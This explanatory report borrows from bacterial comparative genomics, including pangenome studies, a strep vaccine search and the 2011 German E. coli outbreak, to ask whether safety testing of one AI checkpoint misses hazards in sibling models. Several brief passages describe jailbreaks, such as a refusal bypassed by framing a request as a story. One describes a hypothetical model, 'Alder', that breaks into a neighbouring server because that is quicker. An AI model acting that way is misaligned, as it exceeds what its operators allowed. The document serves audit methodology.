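# Comparative genomics as a model for auditing AI model families: does testing one checkpoint miss hazards that other versions carry?

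## What are a strain, a model family and a checkpoint?

A safety test of an AI model examines one set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Researchers and companies often quote the result as a fact about a whole family of related models. Microbiologists long took the DNA of one member of a bacterial species as the standard for the rest in a similar way. Many now practise comparative genomics, which compares the DNA of many members. Whether model families need the same treatment depends partly on what "strain", "model family" and "checkpoint" mean, and neither field uses its terms quite consistently.

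Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), benchmarks test a single saved model, and researchers then treat the list of successful prompts as a property of the training data and the safety training. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) had already distinguished the model being tested, which it called an artifact, from the procedure that produced it.

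### The biological terms

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for one product of the cell, usually a protein. The genome is all of an organism's DNA. A bacterium reproduces by copying its genome and dividing in two, so the daughter cells begin almost identical. Their descendants' genomes diverge slowly through copying errors, and more abruptly when a cell takes up whole genes from a neighbour, which may belong to another species.

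Zoologists often define a species as animals that can interbreed, but bacteria do not breed, so microbiologists classify them largely by similarity. A common measure, average nucleotide identity, is the percentage of DNA letters that match in the stretches two genomes share. Rodriguez-R, Conrad and colleagues (2023), in *An ANI gap within bacterial species*, put the boundary of a species at about 95%, and about 97% of named species contain only organisms whose genomes are more alike than that. Genomes within a species can still differ substantially, because 5% of a genome of five million letters is 250,000 differences, and the measure does not count genes that only one of the two genomes has.

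A *strain* is a genetically distinct lineage within a species. How distinct it must be is a matter of convention. *Strain-level epidemiology of microbial communities and the human microbiome* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) notes that neither "strain" nor "species" has a universal definition. The official code for naming bacteria defines a strain as "the descendants of a single isolation in pure culture", which is hard to apply when researchers sequence DNA directly from soil or stool without growing the bacteria. Rodriguez-R and colleagues propose a threshold of 99.99% identity, at which two genomes typically share more than 99% of their genes. They would make an exception if one of two near-identical genomes carried, say, a gene for antibiotic resistance, because that gene may matter more to a physician than all the others.

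An *isolate* is one sample of a strain, taken from a patient, a food or the environment. A *reference genome* is the sequence against which researchers compare new ones. It can be the genome of one chosen individual, a consensus drawn from a population, a version in which every gene works, or a maximal genome containing every sequence anyone has detected. According to *Computational pan-genomics* (Marschall, Marz and colleagues, 2016), many early references were instead patchworks of whatever material the laboratory had available. The *pangenome* is the set of all genes found in any strain of a species. It consists of the *core genome*, which all or nearly all strains have, and the *accessory genome*, which only some strains have.

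### The terms for models

A language model starts as a network with random weights. *Pretraining* adjusts those weights over billions or trillions of examples until the model predicts text well. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a passage but has not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse them. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the main post-training techniques: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Developers often add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. *Fine-tuning* means any further training of an existing model on additional data, and anyone who holds the weights can do it.

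The *data recipe* is the training corpus and the filtering and mixing choices that define it. A *training run* is one training of a model from start to finish. A formula generates much of the randomness in a run, and the *seed* is the number that starts the formula. In pretraining, the seed typically fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Using the same recipe with another seed gives another run and a different model. Even repeating the seed does not quite guarantee the same model. Chang and colleagues point to the graphics processors, which do not always perform a calculation in exactly the same way, so small discrepancies can enter a run and grow.

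A *checkpoint* is the saved weights of a model at one moment of training. Every released model is therefore a checkpoint, but a developer's disks usually hold many more. When Sellam and colleagues repeated the pretraining of BERT, an early language model from Google, they published the final checkpoints of 25 runs, and for five of those runs another 28 checkpoints each from along the way. (A model can also give two different answers to the same prompt, because the software picks words partly at random. That is variation within one model and produces no new member of the family.)

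*Model family* has two common senses. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models, groups them by provider, so a family is what one organisation released. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) treats a family as a tree of descent, made up of a base model and everything that people have made from it. A hobbyist's fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3 belongs to Llama's tree but is not one of Meta's releases. The small and large versions of Llama 3 share a provider but have no common ancestor, because their training started from different random weights. An auditor has reason to care about all of these models, so this report uses a broad sense, in which a family is any set of models that share a developer's recipe or a common ancestor. That includes repeated runs, checkpoints, sizes and releases, as well as *derivatives*,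 which people make from another model by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation (training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher").

### From random weights to a public fine-tune

Suppose a laboratory builds a model named Alder. Most companies keep the details of such work private, but the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows where a real model family branches into different versions.

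The laboratory first chooses the data recipe and the model's size. Filtering the web pages differently, or using 32 billion weights instead of 7 billion, would produce a sibling model. So would a different random seed, which the laboratory picks next. It must also decide when to stop pretraining. The Olmo team planned its larger model's schedule around 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and stopped at 5.5 trillion. A checkpoint from a week earlier or later is a closer sibling.

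Next comes midtraining, a shorter stage on higher-quality data, in which developers deliberately create siblings. Ettinger and colleagues tried five candidate data mixes. They then ran the stage twice for the 32-billion model, with different seeds, and averaged the two sets of weights because the average scored better than either. Its predecessor, OLMo 2, was mostly made the same way. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes averaging three such runs for the 7-billion model and four for each of the larger ones. For the smallest OLMo 2, the institute instead chose one candidate run as the final model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) records that the institute released three midtraining runs of this model, with the seeds 42, 666 and 42069. It can still be hard to tell which weights a public name refers to. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the files' digital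 fingerprints and found a discrepancy between the main public version and the checkpoint that the documentation pointed to.

Alder next learns to handle long documents, in a stage with its own data and settings, and then enters post-training. Theory gives little guidance on post-training, so developers experiment. For supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo team ran four learning rates in parallel (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights), and it tested a range of learning rates again for preference training. Each trial left a sibling checkpoint on disk. The team also made several products from one base model: a version that reasons at length before it answers, a version that answers directly, and a set of experimental models trained by reinforcement learning alone. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for 21 more days and published the result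 as Olmo 3.1. If Alder's developers had done the same, users would have seen two checkpoints from the same run under different names.

Finally, a stranger downloads Alder, fine-tunes it on legal questions and posts the result. Others compress it, attach small modules or merge it with another model. Laufer and colleagues mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One of these, an IBM Granite model, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Of the 18 made directly from it, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations, which are copies that store each weight with fewer digits.

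Pretraining and the other base stages took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A sibling from an early fork therefore takes nearly as long to train as the original, while one from a late fork may take an afternoon. Most existing siblings come from late forks.

### Three kinds of hazard

A test also needs a specific target. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, which is too broad for examining a model. An auditor can look for a dangerous capability, a harmful tendency, or a weakness in the safeguards, and a model can easily have one of these without the others.

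Whether Alder can write working code for breaking into computer networks is a question of capability. Auditors often test this on a *helpful-only version*, which has not been trained to refuse, because a refusal conceals what the model could have done. If an administrator asks Alder to repair one server and Alder breaks into the neighbouring server because that is quicker, the fault is a tendency (also called a "propensity" in the literature), since nobody asked for an attack. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. If Alder refuses a plain request for attack code but supplies it when the user puts the request inside a short story, the safeguard is weak. Some safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs, are separate from the weights, so two services running identical weights may differ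 in how easily a user can bypass their safeguards.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also draws part of this distinction. It lists harmful capabilities and harmful propensities separately when it discusses what the choice of pretraining data can prevent.

The distinction between capabilities, refusals and tendencies matters for sampling because the three may vary by different amounts. *Between-run variance* is how much a measured trait differs among models from separate runs of one recipe, apart from measurement noise. It might be small for capabilities, which draw on an enormous corpus that every run shares. It may be larger for refusals, which depend on far fewer examples. A jailbreak works where those examples left a gap, and chance differences between runs could well determine where the gaps are. Tendencies are harder to predict. These are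 guesses until someone measures the variance, but they are a reason not to assume that two siblings with equal scores on a skill test will yield to the same jailbreak.

### The argument from genomics

The case for testing several members of a model family borrows its form from microbiology. It has four steps.

1. Members of a group differ in content. Two strains of one bacterial species can differ in 30% or more of their genes, by the figure that Yan and colleagues give.
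2. What differs includes what makes some members dangerous. Most people carry harmless *Escherichia coli* in the gut, and the strain O157:H7 of the same species causes acute disease. Another strain, Nissle 1917, generally counts as a probiotic, as *Quantifying Metagenomic Strain Associations from Microbiomes with Anpan* notes.
3. One member cannot show what the others carry.
4. Testing several members is worth the cost.

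The bacterial examples illustrate the steps of the argument but don't show that model families behave the same way. The argument could fail for model families if siblings differ a good deal in style or trivia but hardly at all in anything hazardous. It could also fail if their hazards differ predictably, so that testing one member and knowing something about how the others were made would be enough.

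The claim that one member cannot show what the others carry also applies mainly to clean results, which developers hope to quote. A hazard in the tested model proves that the family can contain it, but a clean result does not prove that the other members lack it.

The claim about cost is a judgement that depends on three quantities: the chance *p* that testing one more member reveals a hazard the earlier tests missed, the harm *H* that the discovery would avert, and the cost *c* of the test. The extra test is worth running when *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. If a test costs $50,000 and the chance is one in a hundred, the harm averted must exceed $5 million. For bacteria, *c* is the price of collecting and sequencing a strain that already exists, but for models it may include training the sibling first. *H* also varies. A midtraining run that stays on a developer's disk harms nobody directly,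 though testing it may help predict what the next retraining will bring, while a fine-tune with a million downloads could harm many people.

### Which levels correspond

To carry the argument over, one has to say which models stand in for strains. The pairing below is provisional.

| Level in biology | What its members share | Level in models | What its members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Genomes about 95% identical or more | Data recipe | A corpus and the choices of filtering and mixing |
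| Strain | A recent ancestor and a nearly identical genome | Training run | One set of starting weights and one course of training |
| Isolates of one strain from one patient | The same lineage, with a few changed letters | Checkpoints of one run | The same run, saved at different moments |

The last row needs the words "of one strain" because a person can carry more than one. *Assessing live microbial therapeutic transmission* reports that dozens of isolates of a species from one person's gut fall into one to three tight clusters, with only a few small variants between isolates in the same cluster. The boundary between clusters is again a convention. *Multi-strain carriage and intrahost diversity of Staphylococcus aureus among Indigenous adults* split isolates of the same genetic type into separate strains at a cut-off of 100 single-letter differences.

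The table has no row for post-training or public fine-tunes, and a merged model fits badly into any scheme based on cell division because it has two or more parents. Laufer and colleagues use a different analogy, likening fine-tuning to asexual reproduction and treating the text that describes each model, such as its licence, language and task, as its DNA. That suits a study of how models spread among developers, but an audit needs to track what is inherited in the weights and in the behaviour they produce.

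## Why does one genome fail to describe a pathogen species?

For roughly the first ten years of bacterial genomics, laboratories sequenced one or two strains of a species and used those genomes to look for drug targets, explain where the species lived and trace its evolution. The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR), a sequencing centre in Maryland, acknowledged in a 2005 press release, *Researchers Predict Infinite Genomes*, that the representative genome often came from whichever strain was easiest to collect or grow.

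Theory and price both favoured sequencing only one genome per species. According to *The pangenome* (Guerra, 2026), microbiologists had long pictured bacterial populations as sets of stable lineages whose genes rarely rearranged. If so, a second genome would mostly repeat the first. Sequencing a billion letters of DNA cost more than $5 million in 2001 and costs about $5 today. At those rates, reading a genome of five million letters eight times over to catch errors would have cost about $200,000 in 2001 and would cost about 20 cents now, excluding sample preparation and assembly.

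### Three strains of *E. coli*

The first serious evidence against relying on a single reference genome came from a comparison of three strains of *E. coli*. In *Extensive mosaic structure revealed by the complete genome sequence of uropathogenic Escherichia coli* (2002), Welch and colleagues sequenced CFT073, which infects the urinary tract and kidneys, and compared it with EDL933, which belongs to the dangerous O157:H7 type, and MG1655, a harmless laboratory strain. Only 39.2% of the proteins were common to all three.

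Welch and colleagues calculated the 39% figure by pooling the proteins of all three strains, counting each distinct protein once, and finding the fraction of the pool that occurred in every strain. Guerra's review says that the strains "shared only about 39% of their genes", which is easy to misread as meaning that 61% of each strain's genes were missing from the others. Suppose that three strains have 100 genes each, of which 66 occur in all three and 34 occur only in that strain. The pool then contains 66 + 34 + 34 + 34 = 168 genes, and the shared genes make up 39% of the pool but 66% of each strain. The real strains overlap less neatly, but the same arithmetic applies. *Genome reannotation of Escherichia coli CFT073 with new insights into virulence* classes 75% of the DNA in CFT073 as conserved backbone and the other 25% as islands specific to the strain.

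Both ways of counting are legitimate. A physician who wants to know how closely a patient's strain resembles the textbook strain needs the percentage of a single genome that is shared. Someone deciding whether one strain can stand in for the others should divide by the pool, because it includes the genes that the chosen strain lacks. The 39.2% does not estimate how much two random *E. coli* differ, because Welch and colleagues compared two very different pathogens and a laboratory strain.

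They also found that the two pathogens differed from each other as much as either differed from the harmless strain. CFT073 lacks the toxins found in some diarrhoea-causing strains, but it has unusually many genes for attaching to surfaces and capturing iron. Knowing one dangerous strain well was therefore poor preparation for another, and adding a single pathogenic reference genome to the harmless one would not have solved the problem.

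### Eight strains of group B *Streptococcus*

Three years later, Tettelin, Masignani and colleagues (2005), in *Genome analysis of multiple pathogenic isolates of Streptococcus agalactiae*, asked how many genomes it takes to describe a species. This bacterium, also called group B *Streptococcus*, lives harmlessly in many healthy adults but is a leading cause of serious infection in newborns. Physicians sort it into types, called serotypes, by the sugar coat around the cell. Nine serotypes were known, and five of them (Ia, Ib, II, III and V) caused more than 90% of human infections in the United States.

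Tettelin and colleagues chose their strains to cover those five serotypes. Two genomes were already available, one of type III and one of type V. The team added six more, one complete and five as drafts, for a total of two strains each of types Ia, III and V, and one each of types Ib and II. The sample was broad with respect to disease, but it was not randomly drawn from the species and included none of the four rarer serotypes.

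Copies of a gene in different strains are rarely identical, so the team counted a gene as shared if a search found a match in the other strain with at least 50% similarity over at least half the gene's length. It then added the eight genomes one at a time, in every possible order, and recorded how many genes were common to all the strains included so far. The number fell at first and then levelled off. From a curve fitted to the counts, the team estimated that the core genome, the set of genes shared by all strains, contains 1,806 genes (95% confidence interval 1,750 to 1,841).

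TIGR counted another 439 genes in an average strain that at least one of the other strains lacked, so the core made up about 80% of any one genome. Medini and colleagues (2005) put the pangenome of all eight strains at 2,713 genes, 907 of them accessory. A laboratory that sequenced only one average strain would therefore have found the whole core but just under half of those 907 accessory genes. Even the eight-strain total was incomplete, since the eighth genome still contained genes that none of the other seven had.

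The loss would also have depended on which strain the laboratory picked. Tettelin and colleagues found 358 genes that occurred in only one of the eight strains. NEM316, a type III strain, had 137 of them, and the type II strain had 13. Researchers could not have predicted this difference from the overall size of the genomes, because all eight had similar lengths and numbers of genes.

Serotype was not a good guide to gene content either. Strains of different serotypes often shared more genes than strains of the same serotype. The two most similar genomes belonged to types V and III, while the two least similar belonged to types Ia and Ib, whose coats are related. A laboratory that picked one strain per serotype would have covered the different coats but might have missed some of the variety in genes.

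The core gene count is more consistent across analyses than the accessory count. Maione, Margarit and colleagues (2005), in *Identification of a Universal Group B Streptococcus Vaccine by Multiple Genome Screen*, analysed the same eight strains and reported 1,811 core genes, almost the same number, but only 765 variable genes instead of 907. This fits Guerra's general warning that the size of a pangenome depends on the software, the matching thresholds and the quality of the sequences, as well as on the bacteria. One of the five draft genomes was so fragmented that the gene-finding program predicted more than 3,500 genes, far above the normal number. Some apparent differences between strains are measurement errors, and a count of differences means little without an estimate of how many are errors.

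### How strains gain and lose genes

Bacteria can acquire genes from cells other than their parent, a process called *horizontal gene transfer*. Many can pass a plasmid, a small piece of DNA separate from the main chromosome, to a neighbour on contact. Genes can also arrive through bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Some phages insert their DNA into the host's chromosome and lie dormant there, so the cell copies the viral genes, along with any toxin gene the virus carried, every time it divides. Some bacteria also take up loose DNA from their surroundings. Bacteria lose genes too, when a cell fails to pass a plasmid to a daughter cell or when a copying error deletes part of the chromosome.

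Tettelin and colleagues found signs of this gene transfer throughout their eight strains. Long stretches of genes ran in the same order across strains, interrupted by 69 islands of DNA that were each missing from at least one strain. Some islands had an unusual mix of DNA letters, which suggests that they came from another organism. Genes from phages made up about 10% of the genes found in only one strain. Four of the eight strains also had nearly identical copies of a mobile element that carries a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline and is known from another bacterium, *Enterococcus faecium*. The close match suggests that the strains had acquired the element recently. A researcher who chose one of the other four strains as the reference would not have known that the element was circulating in the species.

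Toxin and resistance genes are often accessory because they are useful only in some places. A cell needs the genes for copying DNA and building proteins wherever it lives, and a lineage that loses one usually dies out. But a gene for resisting tetracycline helps only where there is tetracycline, and elsewhere a cell can lose it without harm, or even with a slight benefit. Such genes tend to come and go. Plasmids and phages also spread them between lineages, so close relatives may differ in these genes. Tettelin and colleagues concluded that most of the traits linked to virulence, resistance and coat type belong to the accessory genome.

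Many genetic differences between two strains are a reason to check whether one is more dangerous, but they don't establish that it is. Most of the accessory genes in the study had no known function, and many probably have nothing to do with disease. Core genes also contribute to disease, since some encode proteins that every infection depends on.

In bacteria, then, the process that makes strains differ also distributes many of the hazards. That is why pathogens support the second step of the argument from genomics so well, namely that the variable part includes what makes some members dangerous. Retraining a language model does not necessarily have the same effect.

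Before sequencing became cheap, laboratories often compared strains by testing each one for a list of known genes taken from a reference genome. This method could show which of those genes a new strain lacked, but it missed any gene that was not in the reference.

### The search for a vaccine

Researchers also sequenced group B *Streptococcus* to help develop a vaccine. At the time, the bacterium caused about 2,500 infections and 100 deaths a year among American infants under three months old. Researchers had made experimental vaccines from its sugar coat, but each worked only against its own serotype. A vaccine designed for the American types would not have protected against types VI and VIII, which were common among women in Japan. Maione and colleagues looked for proteins that might protect against all serotypes.

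They used software to predict which genes in the eight genomes code for proteins on the cell's surface or outside the cell, where antibodies can reach them. The search gave 589 candidates, 396 from the core genes and 193 from the variable genes. The team managed to produce 312 of these proteins in the laboratory and vaccinated female mice with each one. It then exposed their newborn pups to a dose of bacteria that normally killed 80 to 90% of them. Four proteins significantly improved the pups' survival, and only one of these came from the core genes.

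Maione and colleagues next tested each of the four proteins against six strains, although two have results for only five.

| Protein | Where the gene occurs | Strains with a result | Strains with significant protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBS80 | Some strains | 6 | 2 |
| GBS67 | Some strains | 6 | 4 |
| GBS104 | Some strains | 5 | 2 |
| GBS322 (Sip) | All eight sequenced strains | 5 | 3 |

No single protein protected against all the strains. The protein GBS80 prevented 88.5% of the deaths that strain COH1 would otherwise have caused, but none of those from strain 515, which lacks the gene for it. A laboratory that worked only with COH1 would have thought it had an excellent vaccine, but it would never have found the protein if it had worked only with 515.

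Every sequenced strain has the gene for the core protein, Sip, so it would have looked universal from genetic data alone, yet it gave no protection against COH1. Maione and colleagues measured how strongly antibodies attached to living bacteria and found that strains with the same gene exposed very different amounts of the protein on their surfaces. Protection increased with exposure. Even though every strain had the gene, they still had to test the protein's effect in several.

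A mixture of the four proteins did much better. In tests against 12 strains, 89% of the vaccinated pups survived, compared with 18% of the others. Protection against individual strains ranged from 59% to 100%. In a wider collection of 37 isolates, at least one of the four proteins was well exposed on 32. These results come from mice, and as of 2024 no vaccine against the bacterium was licensed. But a search confined to one strain would probably have missed part of the mixture, since three of the four proteins came from genes that some strains lack.

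### The German outbreak of 2011

On 19 May 2011, health officials in Hamburg asked the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, to help investigate three children with haemolytic uraemic syndrome. In this illness, a bacterial toxin, usually Shiga toxin from *E. coli*, leads to the destruction of red blood cells and can make the kidneys fail. The institute's team arrived the next day and found that adults were falling ill too. That was unusual. Children under five had made up 69% of German cases in the previous decade, but only 2% in this outbreak.

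The Robert Koch Institute's *Final presentation and evaluation of epidemiological findings in the EHEC O104:H4 outbreak* (2011) attributes 855 cases of the syndrome, 2,987 other cases of gastroenteritis and 53 deaths to the outbreak. *Epidemic profile of Shiga-toxin-producing Escherichia coli O104:H4 outbreak in Germany* (2011) gives totals of 3,816 cases and 54 deaths. The outbreak had more patients with the syndrome than any other on record. Investigators traced it to raw sprouts from one company in Lower Saxony, and traced the seeds to Egypt.

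Worldwide, the usual cause of the syndrome is the O157 type of *E. coli*. The German strain belonged to a rare type, O104:H4, so a laboratory that tested a patient's sample only for O157 would have missed it. Germany's national reference centre detected the strain because it routinely tested for three genes associated with dangerous strains of any type. It received samples on 19 and 20 May, and by 23 May it had found one of the genes, the one for Shiga toxin 2. The other two were absent, including one that is typical of the familiar dangerous strains. The centre identified the full type two days later. An audit that selects models by name or reputation could miss a hazard in the same way that a test for O157 alone would have missed this strain.

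The institute had already isolated an O104:H4 strain in 2001, and a German reference collection held it. Others had been reported from France, Korea, Georgia and Finland. No one could tell from the collection which O104:H4 strain would cause a large outbreak, or when.

Sequencing explained the odd test results. In *Origins of the E. coli Strain Causing an Outbreak of Hemolytic–Uremic Syndrome*, Rasko, Webster and colleagues (2011) sequenced an isolate from a Hamburg patient and compared its genome with those of seven other O104:H4 strains from Africa and dozens of other *E. coli*. The outbreak strain was an enteroaggregative *E. coli*, a group that sticks to the lining of the gut and commonly causes diarrhoea but does not usually make Shiga toxin. An ancestor had acquired the toxin gene from a phage. Unlike most of the other O104:H4 strains, the outbreak strain also carried a plasmid with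 a gene for resistance to important antibiotics.

None of the seven African strains had the toxin-bearing phage, although most were otherwise closely related to the German strain. Three of them came from children who did not have diarrhoea. The phage is about 60,000 letters long, or roughly 1% of the outbreak strain's genome. These bacteria were nearly the same overall, so an expert who had examined only an African isolate would have had no reason to expect a close relative to cause kidney failure.

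Rasko and colleagues left open whether the outbreak was so large because the strain was exceptionally virulent or because ordinary food contamination gave it an exceptional opportunity to spread. Only three enteroaggregative genomes were available before 2011. A larger catalogue might have included an earlier strain with the same kind of phage, since physicians had seen a few such strains. But more sequencing would not necessarily have given a warning, because a catalogue includes only strains that somebody has collected, and gene transfer can produce a new combination afterwards.

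### Species whose strains hardly differ

Not every species varies this much. Tettelin and colleagues repeated their analysis on eight strains of *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, and found no new genes after the fourth genome. Four genomes seemed to be enough to describe that species, and even one would have been a fairly good guide. *Buchnera aphidicola*, which lives inside the cells of aphids, varies even less, having acquired no genes for at least 50 million years.

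*Buchnera* strains probably differ little because they rarely meet other bacteria from which they could acquire DNA, and *B. anthracis* strains because the species evolved recently and its lineages have had little time to diverge. Group B *Streptococcus* and *E. coli*, by contrast, live in the human gut among hundreds of other species. A biologist who knows how a species lives can guess how much its strains will differ, but still has to sequence several of them to find out.

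Anthrax also shows why a small amount of variation can matter. The little variation that Tettelin and colleagues describe in the species involves its virulence plasmids, which carry the anthrax toxin genes. Two strains could therefore match in almost every gene and still differ in the few that make the species dangerous. Similarly, an auditor who learned that two models agreed on 99% of ordinary questions would still need to examine the other 1%.

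The uniformity may partly reflect how the strains were sampled or how the species was defined. Tettelin and colleagues acknowledged that their eight anthrax strains might all have come from one branch of the species. They also suggested that *B. anthracis* might not be a separate species but a single lineage of *Bacillus cereus*, a common relative, that acquired the toxin plasmid. Under that classification, the same anthrax strains would belong to a more varied species. The uniformity of a model family likewise depends on which versions the developer counts. The family will be very uniform if it includes only the last few checkpoints of one run, but probably not if it includes every public fine-tune.

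## How many strains must be sequenced, and which ones?

The group B *Streptococcus* team had eight genomes and wanted to know how many it would take to find every gene in the species. Their mathematical analysis showed that "there is no such number", although they had expected a finite number larger than eight, as Medini, Donati and colleagues (2020) recall in *The Pangenome: A Data-Driven Discovery in Biology*.

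### The accumulation curve

The team reached that answer by counting the genes in one genome, then the genes in a second that the first lacked, then the genes in a third that neither had, and so on. A plot of the running total against the number of genomes is called an *accumulation curve*. It usually rises steeply and then flattens, because later genomes contain mostly genes that have already been counted.

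The order in which genomes are added affects the curve, because the last one contributes only the genes that no other strain has, and some strains have many more of these than others. Tettelin and colleagues therefore averaged over all possible orders. On average, the second genome added 161 new genes, the fifth added 54, and the eighth added about 45 (the 358 genes found in only one strain, divided by eight). A curve fitted to the counts levelled off at 33 new genes per genome (95% confidence interval 22 to 42) instead of falling to zero, which, taken literally, means that new genes would keep appearing however many genomes were sequenced.

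That prediction troubled the team. When more genomes became available, as Medini, Donati and colleagues explain, a power law described the growth better:

G = kN^g

Here G is the number of different genes found in N genomes, k is roughly the number in the first genome, and g sets how fast the total grows. If g is 0, further genomes add no new genes. If g is between 0 and 1, each genome adds fewer new genes than the one before, but the total has no upper limit. Linguists call this formula Heaps' law and use it to describe how the number of different words increases with the amount of text, which it does because rare words keep turning up.

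A pangenome is *closed* if a modest number of genomes contains nearly all of its genes, and *open* if the total number of genes keeps growing as genomes are added. Strictly, any g above 0 means an open pangenome, but almost no species has a g of exactly 0, so some researchers draw the line at 0.3. Guerra reports a g of 0.132 for *Candidatus* Liberibacter asiaticus, a bacterium that lives inside other organisms' cells, and 0.702 for *Collimonas*, a group common in the environment. Doubling the number of genomes multiplies the total by 2^g, which would add about 10% more genes for *Liberibacter* and 63% for *Collimonas*. Part of the variety in *Collimonas* comes from pooling several species, because it is a whole genus.

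Even with good data, it can be hard to tell whether a pangenome is open or closed. *Structure and dynamics of the pan-genome of Streptococcus pneumoniae* fits the number of new genes in the nth genome of this common cause of pneumonia with the formula 295/n. The tenth genome would add about 30 new genes and the thousandth about 0.3, but the total would grow without limit, by about 680 genes for every tenfold increase in the number of genomes. If the number of new genes fell in inverse proportion to any power of n greater than 1, the total would have a ceiling. The fitted power was 1.0, give or take 0.15, so the data were not precise enough to show whether the pangenome was open.

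A later collection of group B *Streptococcus* genomes allows a rough check on the 2005 forecast that new genes would keep appearing. Lee and Andam (2022), in *Frequencies and characteristics of genome-wide recombination*, counted 18,913 different genes in 1,081 genomes, and the total was still rising, so the forecast was right at least over that range. A steady 33 new genes per genome would have produced about 38,000, but this isn't a fair test of the rate because five closely related groups made up 40% of the collection, and near-relatives add few new genes.

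The core genome differed even more. Tettelin and colleagues estimated 1,806 core genes, while Lee and Andam found only 575 in at least 99% of the genomes. An average strain has about 2,000 genes, so the core would make up 28% of a genome instead of 80%. Bacteria that similar are unlikely to share so few genes, so much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams counted.

### How errors inflate the count

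Guerra argues that a pangenome is a statistical model and not a fixed property of a species, because its size depends on which strains are chosen, the quality of the sequences and the software. For example, a strict matching threshold can split two versions of one gene into two separate genes, which shrinks the core genome and enlarges the accessory genome.

*Producing polished prokaryotic pangenomes with the Panaroo pipeline* (Tonkin-Hill, MacAlasdair and colleagues, 2020) tested pangenome software on 413 genomes of the tuberculosis bacterium from an outbreak in London. No two genomes differed by more than nine letters of DNA, so the programs should have found almost no accessory genes. Five widely used programs nevertheless reported between 2,584 and 3,670. Most of the excess came from genes that the sequencing had left in fragments. In other cases, the gene-finding software had recognised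 a gene in one genome but missed virtually the same DNA in another.

Errors like these accumulate as a collection grows because each new error can look like a new gene, whereas a real gene tends to recur across strains and the software counts it once. Suppose all strains of a species have the same 4,000 genes and the software reports one false gene for every thousand real ones. Each genome then adds four false genes, so after a thousand genomes the species appears to have 4,000 accessory genes when it has none.

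Tonkin-Hill and colleagues were testing their own program, Panaroo, which corrects such mistakes by comparing genomes and reported about a tenth as many accessory genes. Their main point is supported by a later study from another group, *Pitfalls of bacterial pan-genome analysis approaches* (2025). Marin, Quinones-Olvera and colleagues ran four programs with many settings on the same 151 tuberculosis genomes and obtained between 277 and 3,602 accessory genes. Panaroo was among the two most consistent programs. Roary, which Lee and Andam used, gave between 538 and 2,912.

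These errors matter most for species that vary little. Marin and colleagues found that about half of the apparent gene absences in tuberculosis came from inconsistent annotation of DNA that was present, compared with only about 1% in *E. coli* and *Staphylococcus aureus*. Estimates of the *E. coli* accessory genome still ranged from 9,201 to 25,101 genes for the same 50 genomes, depending on the software, but even the lowest estimate showed substantial variation within the species.

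A fairly small error rate could also have produced the 2005 estimate of 33 new genes, which is about 1.5% of a group B *Streptococcus* genome. Tettelin and colleagues partly guarded against this by searching for each gene in the other strains' DNA as well as in their lists of predicted genes. They also found no new genes after the fourth anthrax genome, which suggests that the new *Streptococcus* genes were not simply errors of the method. But this control was imperfect because the anthrax genomes were complete, while five of the eight *Streptococcus* genomes were drafts.

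Hundreds of genomes from one outbreak make a species' pangenome look closed, and Guerra recommends removing near-duplicates before estimating it. Including a neighbouring species makes the pangenome look open. *Diversification of gene content in the Mycobacterium tuberculosis complex* finds a closed pangenome for the tuberculosis bacteria and suggests that some studies found an open one partly because they included *M. canettii*, which the paper places outside the group.

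### The detection rule

A public health laboratory usually wants to be reasonably sure of finding a particular kind of strain if that kind is at all common, and rarely needs every gene in the species. It can calculate how many strains it must sequence to be that sure.

Suppose that a share p of strains carries some trait, such as a toxin gene. One strain picked at random lacks the trait with probability 1 − p. If the picks are independent, the probabilities multiply, so all of n strains lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. To have confidence c of finding at least one carrier, the laboratory needs this probability of missing them all to be no more than 1 − c:

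(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − c

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p) gives the number of samples. Because ln(1 − p) is negative, the division reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

To be 95% confident of finding at least one strain with a trait that 5% of strains carry, the laboratory needs 59 samples (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, rounded up). If only 1% of strains carry the trait, it needs 299.

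| Share of strains with the trait | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 95% chance of finding a trait in at least one sample, a study needs roughly 3/p samples, where p is the fraction of strains that carry the trait. A trait that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many samples. Cutting the chance of a miss from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more.

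The formula also works in reverse, and shows that finding no carriers in a small sample rules out little. If eight random strains all lack a trait, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of strains that carry it is 31%. If only one random strain is tested and lacks the trait, the limit is 95%.

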